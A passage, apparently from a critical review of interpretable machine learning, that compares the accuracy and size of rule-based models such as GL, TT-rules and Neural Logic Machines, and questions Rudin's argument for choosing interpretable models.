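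The same argument can also be a reason to use no neural network. Benamira and colleagues tested GL, a linear model built from rules, which reached 85.2% accuracy on the income data with a total size of 23. The small version of TT-rules reached 84.2% with a total size of 673, and they acknowledge that GL offers the better trade-off. TT-rules is more useful where GL does not work, such as on tasks with several classes or genetic data with more than 20,000 features. But on one of the genetic datasets it produced 9,472 rules, and its accuracy of 83.48% was barely above the 83.33% of a simple linear model.

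On most of the datasets, Łukasiewicz networks hardly do better than always giving the same answer, so an exact formula for them is of little use.

Neural NP4G's proved circuits are correct for every family or graph in their domain, so they are not weaker models. Neural Logic Machines also scored 100% on these tasks, but only on samples. However, anyone who can check a circuit against the target rule already has that rule and could run it directly. Hara and Watanabe mention this alternative but do not test it.

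Rudin's argument also assumes that people can choose which model to use. Exact rules for a different network do not help people who need to understand a network already in use.
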